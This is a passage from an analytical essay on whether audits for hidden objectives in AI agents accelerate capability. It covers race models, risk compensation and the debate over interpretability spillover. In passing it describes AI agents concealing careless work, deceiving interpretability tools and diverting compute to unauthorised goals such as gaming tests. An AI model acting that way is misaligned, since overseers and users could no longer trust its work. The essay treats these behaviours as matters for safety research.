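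Developers in this model can already buy as much compute as they find worthwhile, so extra revenue alone, unlike cheaper compute, would change nothing. The result for cheaper compute applies to audits if having many customer orders lets a developer borrow money or rent chips on better terms.

Jensen and colleagues also consider what happens when compute gets cheaper for only one developer, which bears on the hope that audits will move business from careless developers to careful ones. If the advantage is so large that rivals can't compete, the favoured developer no longer needs to hurry and can spend heavily on safety. A small advantage may have the opposite effect, because the developer first puts so much of it into performance that safety falls behind. This can happen even if the favoured developer cares somewhat more about safety than its rival. Moving a few contracts to the more careful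 of two developers therefore might not make their race safer.

### What developers learn from use

Developers have learned from customers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used requests that customers had sent to the company's models, along with others written by paid workers. People ranked the models' answers, and the researchers trained new models to give the kind of answers people preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

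That is a large gain in usefulness from a small amount of feedback, although the model already had most of its underlying knowledge and skill before this training. It also came from ordinary requests that needed no audit. The deployments that audits might make possible are probably less useful for training. A bank's records of suspicious payments are confidential, and since March 2023 OpenAI has not trained on data that businesses send through its API by default. The developer might still learn from the bank's complaints which cases its agent handles badly, but it could learn much of that from its own tests or from less cautious customers.

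Developers can also learn about safety from how their models are used. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), firms that deploy a model can make it safer with their own data, which suits their tasks better than the developer's general data does. If the bank catches its agent hiding careless work and the developer corrects this, the bank may then trust the safer agent with more work.

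But concealed faults are slow to appear in use, so early deployment teaches developers least about the faults that a hidden-objective audit is for.

A faster audit leads most directly to more capable models by giving a company's own researchers earlier access to a new model, with no outside customers involved. Gan assumes that AI models help with AI research enough that the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the 18 months as at the beginning. Suppose a company's board doesn't let its researchers use a new model until an auditor has examined it. If the audit takes one month instead of two, the researchers get the better model a month sooner. This effect could be much larger than that of the bank's fees. But it exists only where a board would have waited for the audit, and none of the main public arrangements requires that.

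### Safer cars and faster driving

The third mechanism is competition. A developer that feels safer may release a more capable system, or work faster on the next one, to get ahead of its rivals. This is an example of risk compensation, which economists usually trace to Sam Peltzman, who also wrote the 1973 study of drug approval. His *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) examined the safety devices that American law began to require in new cars in the 1960s.

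Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. Peltzman concluded that the devices had not reduced deaths, because other changes, including riskier driving, had offset almost all of the benefit. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents. This is what one would expect if drivers responded to safer cars by driving faster or less carefully. His comparison of states did not show the same pattern.

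Later evidence for ordinary drivers is less dramatic. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) used data on seat belt use in each American state. They found that seat belts saved lives overall, though fewer than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

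The essay *Notes on risk compensation* reports that the evidence for a large risk compensation effect is apparently strongest in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, citing Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010). Going slightly faster may win a racing driver the race, but it gets a commuter to work only a minute earlier. AI developers competing for a large prize are probably more like the racing driver.

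### One developer without rivals

A developer may take more risk after a safety improvement even if it has no competitors. *Notes on risk compensation* shows why with a simple model. Let S be the amount of safety work that other people have done, and let C measure how capable the developer's system is and how widely the developer deploys it. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If there is no catastrophe, the developer's payoff is C + k, where k is how much better the developer considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The developer therefore maximises

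(C + k)e^(−C/S),

and the best choice is C = S − k whenever S is greater than k. Each extra unit of safety work leads the developer to choose one more unit of capability or deployment.

When k = 1 and the amount of safety work, S, is 2, the developer chooses C = 1 and the probability of avoiding a catastrophe is 61%. If other people double S to 4, the developer chooses C = 3 and the probability falls to 47%. This choice is rational because the developer accepts a higher chance of disaster for a much larger benefit. If S were 1 or less, the developer would deploy nothing and cause no catastrophe. Similarly, if aircraft were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer aircraft would crash.

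The result assumes that greater capability always brings further gains. If the developer cannot achieve or use more than C = 1, doubling the safety work leaves C unchanged and raises the probability of avoiding a catastrophe from 61% to 78%. Modern airlines are close to such a limit, since flying recklessly would save passengers very little time. Further safety improvements have therefore made each flight much safer.

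The model also shows that a credible but invalid audit could make a catastrophe much more likely. Suppose S is really 2, but an audit convinces the developer that it is 4. The developer chooses C = 3 and thinks it has a 47% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The real chance is 22%, whereas it would have been 61% without the audit.

### When better safety technology raises total risk

Competition gives developers another reason to turn safety gains into performance. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues modelled this in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems with human values and share it with every company, yet several years later the companies' systems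 are as risky as before.

In the model, a company must give up some safety to make its system more capable. The breakthrough would make systems safer if companies kept capability the same, but each company can instead use it to build a more capable system at the old level of risk. If all of them do so to outcompete one another, they can lose the whole safety gain.

Whether this happens depends on how much safety concerns were holding the companies back. Careless companies may already be building the most capable systems they can. If so, they can't go faster, and a breakthrough makes their systems safer. Companies that care somewhat about safety have kept performance below that limit, and a small breakthrough may only encourage them to move closer to it. In the model, only a large breakthrough is guaranteed to lower risk.

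Total risk can even be higher than it would have been without the breakthrough, but only if the breakthrough improves safety at every level of performance and the chance of winning the competition depends on performance through one particular formula. Modeling Cooperation considers both conditions restrictive and the outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Losing some or all of the safety gain is a more realistic concern.

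OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that safety concerns do hold back at least one leading developer. In this model, OpenAI would therefore trade some of a safety gain for performance. The decision supports both the claim that better safety tools speed up releases and the worry that developers will trade away part of the added safety.

### Three developers in a race

Gan uses a model to estimate how much of a safety gain such a race might cancel out. In the model, three developers each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research. Gan assumes that they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe on the way, based on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of competition so that each developer chooses 50%.

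A developer that speeds up collects its payoff sooner and has a better chance of winning the main commercial prize. It also makes a catastrophe more likely, but the other two developers bear two-thirds of that added danger. Each developer therefore accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later payoffs, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If one rule binds all three developers, the threshold falls to 0.25% a month, because one of them will win the prize however fast they go. Under that rule they would spend 0.06% of their compute on capability research and take 69 months, and the chance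 of a catastrophe would be 5.8%.

Gan then imposes higher safety spending and lets the developers choose their research shares again. The months in the table come from the formula given earlier.

| Compute spent on safety | Compute spent on capability research in the race | Length of the race | Catastrophe risk in the race | Catastrophe risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75.0% | 5.8% |
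| 10% | 58.9% | 17.1 months | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 15.8 months | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk by more than 21 percentage points, but the most capable system also arrives about two months earlier. Each developer moves faster because an extra month of caution now prevents less harm. The race is still about 13 times as dangerous as development under a common rule with the same safety share.

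A better deception detector might work more like an increase in the productivity of safety research. Suppose the same safety spending produces 25% more knowledge. If developers kept their research share at 50%, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise that share to 61.3% and the risk falls only to 66.1%, so faster racing offsets about 26% of the safety gain. When safety research becomes 50% more productive, faster racing offsets about a third. Across the improvements Gan tests, the offset ranges from 26% to 34%. Most of the safety gain remains, as it did with seat belts but not in Peltzman's findings on cars.

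### How far to trust these numbers

Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The 75% starting risk is a judgement, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that developers would spend half their compute on research, so the model is not evidence that they would. If the starting risk is 25%, a common rule still lowers it to 3.8%, but the threshold for accepting a month's delay in the race drops from 8.3% to 1.7%. If the starting risk is below about 11.8%, spending half their compute on research is never the developers' best choice, however strong the competition. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10%, though the model's figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed race.

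Customers matter even less in the model than their 45% share of compute suggests. Their payments don't count towards the developers' payoffs, and compute grows at the same rate however much they buy. In the last row of the table, safety and capability research use all the compute, leaving none for customers. A real company that did this would lose its income. Gan's results therefore bear on risk compensation, but they can't show whether revenue from audited systems speeds up research.

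Everyone in the model also knows how dangerous the race is. But an audit might make a developer think the race is more or less dangerous, and one that revealed a hidden objective could slow the developer down. *Information in risky technology races*, which summarises a related model, warns against relying too heavily on any single model, including its own.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely, advance one and a half steps and receive a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or drawing, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

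The planned comparison found no significant difference in behaviour between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In an unplanned analysis, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so or when they had fallen behind.

If developers behave this way, an audit's reassurance might change their speed less than Gan's model implies, because they watch their rivals more closely than the danger. The race would still be fast, since participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90%. The players risked only their own winnings and could not cause a shared catastrophe, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a company board would weigh one.

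### Safety spending in ordinary markets

Two other papers from late 2026 look at how safety spending changes behaviour in markets, without a race towards a single prize. Tsoy's model has one developer and several competing firms that use its AI system. Each firm wants a certain total amount of safety work, k_m. If the developer contributes n units of general safety data, these are worth n^ρ to the firm, where ρ is between 0 and 1, and the firm adds

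k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ).

Suppose a bank wants 100 units of safety work in total and ρ is 0.5. If the developer contributes 2,500 units, they count as 50, and the bank adds another 50. If the developer contributes 6,400, they count as 80, and the bank adds only 20. Until the developer contributes 10,000 units, its safety work replaces the bank's own and the total stays at 100. Only contributions beyond that make the system safer, because the bank has no work of its own left to cut.

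Tsoy finds that a strict audit standard can raise total safety by forcing the developer to do more. But it also reduces profits, which might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Advocates of auditing expect the opposite. They disagree partly because firms in Tsoy's model already know how safe the system is, so an audit imposes costs without reassuring anyone. The model also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes audits work perfectly.

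In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's model (*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, 2025), a weak safety requirement that applies only to firms adapting a general-purpose AI model can make the final product less safe. The general-purpose model's developer knows that those firms will have to meet the requirement anyway, so it does less safety work itself. Tsoy's model doesn't produce this result, but both suggest that one party may put less effort into safety when another takes responsibility for it.

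Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines AI agents that divert some of a firm's compute from useful work to a task the owner did not authorise, such as scoring well on a test without solving the intended problem. The firm can pay for verification that makes its agents less inclined to do this. If every firm does so, the agents do more useful work, and firms want more employees to work alongside them. This raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable, so the agents have less reason to prefer it to the unauthorised task. This offsets part of the benefit of verification.

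Pinter also finds that firms may invest too much in AI capacity. If they do, a small coordinated shift of spending from capacity to verification can reduce both the diversion and the risk of a loss that affects the whole economy, without sacrificing useful production. This shift would weaken the money mechanism because less would be spent on compute. But it depends on firms acting together, and a developer that sells verified agents may well prefer to spend the proceeds on more chips.

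### Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

An audit could speed up AI progress without making the most capable systems arrive sooner by the same amount. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, made a similar argument about that technique in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had worked on it as a step towards making AI systems do what people want. Critics said it had mainly helped companies sell chatbots and drawn more money into AI.

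Christiano thought RLHF had a small effect on the pace of progress, because simpler methods, such as training models to imitate good answers, would have worked nearly as well. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have built up an "overhang". People would have taken longer to realise how capable AI systems were, and would have spent less on them in the meantime. Once they realised, spending and capabilities would have risen faster and more abruptly.

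Other readers replied that the commercial effect was hard to dismiss so soon after the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI had used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and the chatbot's success had set off a rush of investment and competition. Christiano's point about simpler methods is only a partial answer, because if another company would have released a similar chatbot a year later, RLHF still brought the rush forward by a year.

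Gan's model contains a version of the overhang. A developer that cuts the share of its compute spent on research from 50% to 25% takes 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is short because its stock of compute keeps growing, so it reaches each later stage with more chips than it would have had at full speed. For the same reason, a developer that hurries at first later loses some of the time it gained.

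But Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate regardless of sales. If customers' money pays for new data centres and chip factories, lower sales now mean fewer chips later and a smaller overhang. The money mechanism and Christiano's argument therefore work against each other. The more revenue drives compute growth, the more a delay in adoption permanently slows progress.

People who accept the overhang can still disagree about which months are most valuable for safety. Christiano's argument is more attractive if researchers learn most from studying capable systems, because gradual progress gives them longer to do so. Wei Dai's worry that there are problems nobody in charge has noticed is a reason to want more time before such systems exist. Gan calibrates the model so that safety research is equally productive at every stage, so it can't settle the question.

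An audit that brings a modest system into use early may slow later progress and let developers learn from that system before they build a more dangerous one. An audit that speeds up the final stage offers much less of this benefit. In Gan's baseline, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when little time remains for progress to slow.

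## Capability advancement or safety outcome: the two arguments tested

If one of the two hundred banks installs its agent a year early because of a clean audit, people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how to describe what happened. Some would say that safety research sped up AI, and would blame the people who built the auditor's tools for the earlier deployment. Others would say that the research succeeded, because the bank now has a system it can reasonably trust. The description matters because people who fund or carry out safety research use it to choose between projects.

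### The argument that it is a spillover

The case for calling it a spillover has three steps.

1. Credible audits bring deployment forward.
2. Earlier deployment brings more capable systems sooner, or exposes people to them sooner.
3. People who choose between research projects should therefore count safety work with this effect as advancing capability.

Step 1 is true of cautious buyers, though nobody knows how many there are. Step 2 contains two claims. The first, that people are exposed to agents earlier, follows almost automatically from step 1, because a bank that installs an agent early also exposes its customers to it early. The second, that more capable systems arrive sooner, is much less clear. In rough figures based on Gan's model, 5% more revenue for a developer brought the next system forward by about eight days.

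Research advances capability only if it makes more capable systems arrive earlier. If a critic defends step 2 by pointing to exposure, it doesn't follow in step 3 that the research advanced capability. Exposure may be a serious problem, but the remedy is to limit use, and choosing different research may do little to help.

The idea behind step 3 comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022). They imagine a researcher who wants to raise a model's score on some measure of safety. The researcher might raise only that score, or might raise it by making the model better at reasoning and ordinary tasks. They call the gain in general ability a capabilities externality. Its effect on safety is mixed, because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage.

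Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model becomes more truthful if it gets more facts right, if its confidence better matches how often it is right, or if it stops asserting things it represents as false. Getting more facts right is a capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

Deception detection does very well by this standard, since a probe reads a model's activations without changing its answers. But Hendrycks and Mazeika focus mainly on what research does to models, whereas step 3 is about how gatekeepers respond to the results. They address that response only briefly, when they consider the objection that safety work will create a false perception of safety and get models deployed earlier. They reply that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts, and that researchers should guard against a false sense of security in future.

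That reply was reasonable in 2022, before certificates and insurance policies for AI agents existed. It also addresses only false reassurance, whereas Wei Dai's complaint about legible problems applies even when auditors are right about the fault they looked for.

### Chalk for a doomed climber

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a much more radical argument. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to help her climb. The chalk will get her higher, but it won't stop her from falling, and a fall from higher up could kill her. So you shouldn't give it to her. Their argument about AI has four premises:

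- We are sure that a safety failure will occur. They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- We expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

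Together these premises imply that we shouldn't make AI safer. The authors find this conclusion highly implausible, and challenge readers to say which premise is false. They don't object to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't obviously make the instruments more dangerous over time.

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or an off switch, which limits its reliability. They add that near-perfect safety requires very fine control, which causing damage does not. If people used AI to keep safety and danger in balance, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a disaster.

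Mitigators accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage. The authors think the same obstacles apply, and that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. They concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock face, for example, would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did.

Holists look beyond the first failure. Some hope that a serious accident would teach people more than a minor one, and others hope that the benefits of AI would outweigh even a final catastrophe. A third group thinks that if a catastrophe is coming anyway, we might as well prevent the smaller disasters before it. In the paper's example of this last view, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful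 attack bigger.

They accept the example but doubt that AI is like it, partly because safety measures could bring the catastrophe closer. "If AI seems safe, it will attract additional funding", they write, and the funding will speed up work on a dangerous system. They offer this as a possibility and don't estimate the size of the effect. A credible audit that attracts investment would work through the same mechanism.

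### If failure is not certain

The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Let q be the probability that such a failure ever occurs, and D the damage we expect if it does. A safeguard that changes these to q′ and D′ increases the expected damage only if

q′D′ > qD.

If failure is certain with or without the safeguard, any increase in the damage makes the safeguard harmful. If the safeguard halves the probability of failure, the delayed failure must be more than twice as bad for the safeguard to do harm overall.

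Uncertainty doesn't completely defeat the argument. If an early failure is certain and would kill 10,000 people, while a delayed one would kill a million, the safeguard has to bring the probability of the delayed failure below 1% to reduce expected deaths. The argument therefore depends on whether safeguards reduce the chance of failure faster than delay increases the damage, which has to be settled with evidence rather than analogies with climbers.

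The chance of an eventual failure also depends on how the yearly risk changes. If the risk stays at 10%, a failure will almost surely happen eventually. If it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of a failure ever happening is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues would say that fallible people and equipment stop the risk from falling indefinitely. If it levels off at 0.1% a year, failure is still certain in the long run, but it takes a thousand years on average.

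Their second premise is that a long delay makes things worse, because AI would be far more powerful by the time it failed. This premise ranks outcomes only by the first failure and leaves out the good years before it, yet most people would regard a thousand years without a catastrophe as a great success. The authors reply to holists that weighing those years against the catastrophe is too speculative, but treating them as worthless is speculative too.

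They also acknowledge that the harm a climber can suffer has a maximum, which is death. If AI systems in some future year could already kill everyone, a later failure might be no worse, and the argument would give no reason to withhold safeguards from then on. They doubt that damage from AI has such a maximum, since a system could also keep people alive and torture them.

Unlike a climber's chalk, an audit can give its user a reason to stop. If an auditor finds a hidden objective and the developer abandons the model, the first serious failure may involve a less powerful system than it otherwise would have, or may never happen. In that case, the third premise is false. The comparison with chalk does hold if nobody ever acts on a bad result.

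Publishing an audit failure might also teach people the lesson that some holists expect them to learn from an accident, without the deaths. If the developer fixes the fault quietly, the accident is prevented but the public doesn't learn that lesson.

### Whether to count a success as a cost

A simpler objection to step 3 of the spillover argument is that it would count against every successful safety measure. Suppose one team builds a probe that catches 95% of hidden objectives, and another builds one that does no better than guessing. Banks trust the first and ignore the second, so only the first speeds up deployment. A funder who looked only at spillover would therefore prefer the probe that does no better than guessing.

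A defender of step 3 can reply that a funder can count a project's downside without ignoring its benefit. The useless probe has no spillover, but it doesn't prevent any harm either. If two projects would reduce the risk of a catastrophe equally, and only one would bring more capable systems forward by a month, a funder who worries about speed has good reason to choose the other. Step 3 is sound in this limited form, but it gives no reason to avoid a project merely because buyers will trust it.

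The defender should also count only the acceleration the project adds. If a rival's certificate would have led the bank to buy the agent in the same month anyway, the better probe did not change the purchase date.

Another objection is that the developer and the bank are responsible for what they do with good research. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, firmly rejected arguments that people should avoid useful work because it might lead others to behave badly. He accepted that such arguments can be correct in theory, but thought that in practice they often lead people to reject good work because it isn't perfect. His warning is sensible when distant effects are guesses, but it carries less weight when the effect is predictable and the researcher has promised faster adoption in a grant proposal.

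### What interpretability researchers say about spillover

Ngo was replying to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), which argued that interpretability might be harmful overall. Segerie argued that it gives researchers a false sense of control, because explanations of a model are easy to over-interpret. He felt that some safety research in the big AI companies serves to legitimise their work on capabilities. He also thought that understanding a model would make it easier to improve, so useful results would be too dangerous to publish.

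His example was the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in the text. He wrote that understanding them had already allowed for better model designs.

In a later review of his own post, Segerie withdrew most of his worry about publishing. He thought sparse autoencoders, if they became useful, probably wouldn't boost capabilities much, though he could still imagine interpretability leading to a far more efficient kind of AI. He still worried about false control. He quoted a complaint by Stephen Casper, another researcher, that the autoencoder results had led to a viral claim that interpretability would be solved. Casper had also seen advocates of AI safety called silly in at least one policy memo, on the grounds that the problem was already solved. If Casper is right, people in politics found a research result credible long before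 it could support the conclusions they drew from it.

Nate Soares supports interpretability research but wants people to accept that it has downsides. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he writes that "there are reasons to close even interpretability research", though other reasons may outweigh them. One compromise is to publish findings unless they have obvious uses in building stronger models, and to show those to a few trusted colleagues first. Under this policy, researchers could usually publish work on probes, because a method for detecting a feature seldom suggests a better model design.

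Some people in the field regard spillover as a goal. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University points out that long study of attention, the mechanism that relates one token to others in a model, has led to fundamental improvements in models. He calls on researchers to look for methods with "a clear path from analysis to improvement". He and Soares could agree about which results would improve models and still make opposite decisions about which to pursue.

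Most of this debate concerns direct spillover, in which someone reads a paper and builds a better model. Secrecy can reduce that risk, but it does little about spillover through deployment and may make it worse. An auditor who uses a secret detector can still issue a clean report, and a bank may still believe it, but outside researchers cannot measure how often the detector fails. If the test is published, however, developers can train a model until it passes. Auditors could publish a detector's error rates and keep some test cases private, so that others can judge the method but not train against every case.

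### The argument that it is a safety outcome

The opposing argument also has three steps.

1. Safety work exists so that people use AI systems when, and only when, their use is warranted.
2. A valid audit lets sound systems through and stops the others.
3. Use that rests on a warranted belief is a benefit, so if an audit speeds up such use, the safety work has succeeded.

*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* reports a conversation in which Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, gave an early description of auditing that fits this well. He compared interpretability to a mulligan, a second try at a golf shot. Before deploying an AI, its developers use all their tools to check what it has learned. If it has learned something dangerous, they throw it away and train another. Olah made this conditional on the AI not actively trying to deceive the tools. A hidden-objective audit is most needed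 when the AI may be trying to deceive them.

Step 1 is more controversial than it looks. Segerie wrote that perhaps his main problem with interpretability was that it reinforces the story that people must build powerful, dangerous AI and then align it. He preferred to slow capabilities down through a culture of safety and wait a couple of decades. In his view, safety work is meant to prevent catastrophes, not to enable use. Ngo disagreed because he thinks people must understand what goes on inside AI to make it safe by design.

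The market version of the argument adds that audits help careful developers win sales, as Brundage and colleagues expect. This would improve safety even if the total number of agents in use stayed the same, so the benefit doesn't depend on faster adoption. But it requires audits that careless developers fail, and TRUSTe gave its seals to careless companies.

### When warranted use is not enough

The most obvious objection is that audits may have low validity. Step 3 concerns warranted beliefs, but unwarranted beliefs also speed up deployment. *Interpreting Interpretability*, by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, studied how data scientists use tools that explain the behaviour of machine learning models. MIT Technology Review reported that the tools sometimes helped people spot missing values in the data, but that participants tended to over-trust and misread the charts. The tools made them keener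 to deploy the models, even when they felt that something wasn't quite right, and even when the researchers had manipulated the output so that the explanations made no sense.

That was a small study of older tools, and it didn't involve deception. But it is direct evidence that a technical explanation can speed up deployment without being valid. The participants were data scientists, who know more about their own tools than the bank's managers know about the auditor's methods.

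Another objection is that a decision that is warranted for the buyer may be unwarranted for everyone else. David Krueger calls this problem the "ditch of danger" in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. Nobody has much incentive to deploy a badly aligned system. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful while it is still untrustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge. His example is a developer who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody.

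That chance amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths among roughly eight billion people. Even at only a million dollars per life, the expected loss would be eight billion dollars, or eight times the gain. The developer's own risk is a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which many people would accept for far less than a billion dollars.

The decision model shows the ditch in numbers if the 1,000 buyers from the earlier example, 900 of them cautious, know how good the audit is. With no audits, 5 faulty agents are in use. An audit that catches 60% of faults doesn't satisfy the cautious buyers, so only the bolder ones deploy, and the number of faulty agents falls to 2. At 64%, the audit satisfies the cautious buyers, so they deploy too, and the number rises to about 18. The audit has to catch 90% of faults to bring the number back to 5, and at 98% only 1 faulty agent remains.

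In this example, a slightly better audit makes things much less safe, while a far better one makes them safer than they were without audits. The change is sudden because every cautious buyer has the same tolerance. Real buyers differ, so the change would be more gradual, but the number of faulty agents could still rise before it fell. Krueger's argument therefore supports both making audits much better and limiting deployment until they are. It would support abandoning the research only if nobody could make audits good enough to leave things safer than they were without them.

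The last objection concerns risks inside the developer. The safety-outcome argument relies on a gatekeeper who can refuse a system, but no buyer can stop a developer from using an unreleased model internally. A bank that buys a thoroughly audited agent may be helping to pay for a far more capable model that no outsider has examined. The developer's board could refuse to allow internal use before an audit, but it has an interest in the model's success. The bank has good reason to trust its own agent, but that doesn't justify the developer's use of the other model.

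### Four ways to classify the effect

People who call the effect a spillover or a success are often using different tests without saying so. Four tests are worth separating:

- *Ability.* Does the work make the best existing model better at its tasks?
- *Date.* Does the next frontier system arrive sooner because of the work?
- *Total risk.* Does the expected harm from all the systems in use, including internal ones, rise or fall?
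- *Balance.* How much safety does the work add for each unit of capability?

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the balance test, in which researchers measure how much a method improves a safety goal, such as the AUROC of a detector, and how much it improves general abilities. The most cautious researchers would choose methods that do not improve general abilities at all. Researchers can make both measurements without forecasting what buyers or competitors will do, so this test is much easier to apply than the date or total risk tests.

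Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned the idea into a statistical check on benchmarks. The term safetywashing means presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. To detect it, they took these steps:

1. They collected the scores of several dozen language models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense.
2. They reduced those scores to a single number for each model, using the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the scores along which the models differ most. This number captured about 71% of the variation among chat models.
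3. They ranked the same models on a safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation near 100% means that the benchmark mostly measures general ability. They treated anything under 40% as low.

Among chat models, general ability had a correlation of 78.7% with scores on MT-Bench and 62.1% with scores on Chatbot Arena, two common tests of how well a model's answers match human preferences. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. So a developer could improve its "alignment" scores simply by training a larger model.

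Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with general ability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. A high correlation can mislead too, for example with deception detectors. Cooney and colleagues found that their detectors worked better on more capable models. A benchmark that ranked models by how often detectors caught their lies would probably correlate with general ability, even though the detectors would still be useful for safety.

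The total risk test needs more than a measurement of the model. Hendrycks and Mazeika write risk as

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability,

where the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. The bank lowers the hazard by choosing an agent less likely to have a fault, and raises exposure by putting an agent into use at all. In the decision model, the accurate audit made each deployed agent safer, but when nine buyers in ten were cautious, the extra exposure still doubled the number of faulty agents.

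They also measure reliability in "nines". If p is the probability that nothing goes wrong, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90% is one nine and 99% is two. The audit adds about two-thirds of a nine to each deployed agent. If the number of agents in use grows by a factor of more than about 4.6, the extra exposure outweighs the gain. A balance test applied only to the model can't detect this.

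### Five cases

The table applies the tests to five cases, using numbers from the decision model. The percentages in the table are the chances of deploying a faulty agent. The accurate audit catches 80% of faults, and the cautious buyer would have waited without an audit.

| Case | Ability | Date | Total risk | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate audit, cautious buyer who bears all the losses | No change | Perhaps slightly sooner | Up, from 0% to 1% | Good |
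| Accurate audit, same buyer ignoring harm to others | No change | Perhaps slightly sooner | Up, from 0% to 1%, with much larger losses | Good |
| Trusted audit that catches only 20% of faults | No change | Perhaps slightly sooner | Up, from 0% to 4% | Poor, but looks good if the test is flawed |
| Accurate audit that wins a sale from an unaudited rival | No change | Unclear | Down, from 5% to 1.1% | Good |
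| Accurate audit whose revenue funds unreleased models used internally | No change at first | Sooner inside the company | Probably up, by an unknown amount | Good |

The ability test gives the same result in every case because it measures only direct spillover, such as a developer using the auditor's findings to train a more useful model. Anyone who relies on this test will always conclude that deception detection is harmless.

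The balance test works poorly for buyers who ignore harm to others. Their audit passes, as the cautious buyer's does, because the detector and the agent are identical in both cases. Both audits fail the total risk test. Neither test separates a sensible purchase from a harmful one, because that requires weighing the risk against the benefit. If the buyer bears all the losses, its decision to follow the audit is worth 0.41B on average, where B is the gain from a sound agent. If the losses to everyone total 199B, the same decision leaves society worse off by about 1.1B on average.

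How to judge that harmful purchase also depends on what the buyer would have done without the audit. A bolder buyer would have deployed anyway, at an average loss to society of 9B, so the audit prevents most of the damage. With a mixture of buyers, audits increase the number of faulty agents if fewer than one buyer in five is bold, but society is still better off with audits if at least one in eight is. Between those two shares, audits count as harmful under the total risk test even though their benefits outweigh the added risk.

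When a trusted audit misses most faults, people can apply every test correctly and still be misled by their data. A researcher who measures the detector only on planted objectives that are easy to find will report a good balance between safety and capability, and the buyer will underestimate the total risk. The spillover argument is strongest in this case, because the audit has sped up deployment and added too little safety to count as a safety success.

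The sale won from an unaudited rival supports the safety-outcome argument, because the buyer gets a safer agent. No additional agent comes into use, so advocates can't also cite this sale as evidence that audits speed up adoption. How the sale affects the date of the next frontier system depends on what each developer would do with the money. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a small advantage for the more careful developer can even make the race more dangerous.

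The two tests' results differ most when revenue funds unreleased models. The balance test counts only a detector that improved no model, and the ability test shows no change until the new model is ready. An observer who dates frontier systems by their public release might see no acceleration for months, or ever, if the developer keeps the model for its own research. Meanwhile, the unreleased model might be raising the total risk without any buyer knowing it exists.

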